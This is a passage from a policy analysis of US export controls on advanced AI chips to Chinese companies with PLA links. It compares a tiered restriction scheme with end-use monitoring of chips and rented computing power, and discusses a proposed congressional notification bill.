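| Belongs to the PLA or is a defence university | National University of Defense Technology | Refuse all controlled goods and most ordinary ones |
| Has PLA contracts in its own name | iFlytek Digital | Refuse advanced chips; license other electronics |
| Reported contacts, but no known sale | Zhipu | License chips with close monitoring |
| The PLA uses its published models | DeepSeek | Same as other large developers |
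| State ownership only | The train maker CRRC | No extra restriction |

A tiered system would be fairer than the Pentagon's list, which gives a missile maker and a train maker the same label. Companies would also know what they could change to move down a tier, and would have a reason to turn down PLA work.

Public evidence is a poor measure of military value. A small firm that sells translation software to the PLA through an open tender would rank above one with a classified contract unknown outside China. The PLA could also protect its suppliers by publishing less. DeepSeek would rank near the bottom of the table, even though its models may be more useful to the PLA than anything iFlytek Digital sells. Tiers would therefore work better for servers and test equipment than for the chips that train leading models.

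#### Monitoring the use

Monitoring would let a company have the technology as long as someone could check what it was doing. American officials can inspect a buyer's premises in China only with the cooperation of the Chinese commerce ministry. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a company on its Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and to start the process of adding it to the Entity List after another 60. This gives Beijing a reason to cooperate. Even with that cooperation, inspectors who count servers learn where the chips are but little about what they have computed.

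Rented computing power is easier to monitor than a chip the supplier has handed over. The operator knows who is paying, can see how many chips a job uses, and can cut the customer off. In that respect, a licensed data centre in Malaysia run by a trustworthy company might be safer than the same chips in Shanghai, though the Megaspeed case shows how much this depends on the company being trustworthy.

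An operator would almost certainly notice months of training for a model like V3, but adapting an open model to military documents would look like thousands of other small jobs. Monitoring could therefore enforce a limit on large training runs fairly well, but it would do little to stop small military users.

A House bill from December 2025, the AI Overwatch Act, would require the administration to notify Congress before selling adversaries chips at least as capable as the H20, as it does for large arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Such notice would have shown Congress the approvals for Tencent and Alibaba before the chips shipped, but members would still have needed someone to tell them which buyers worked for the PLA.
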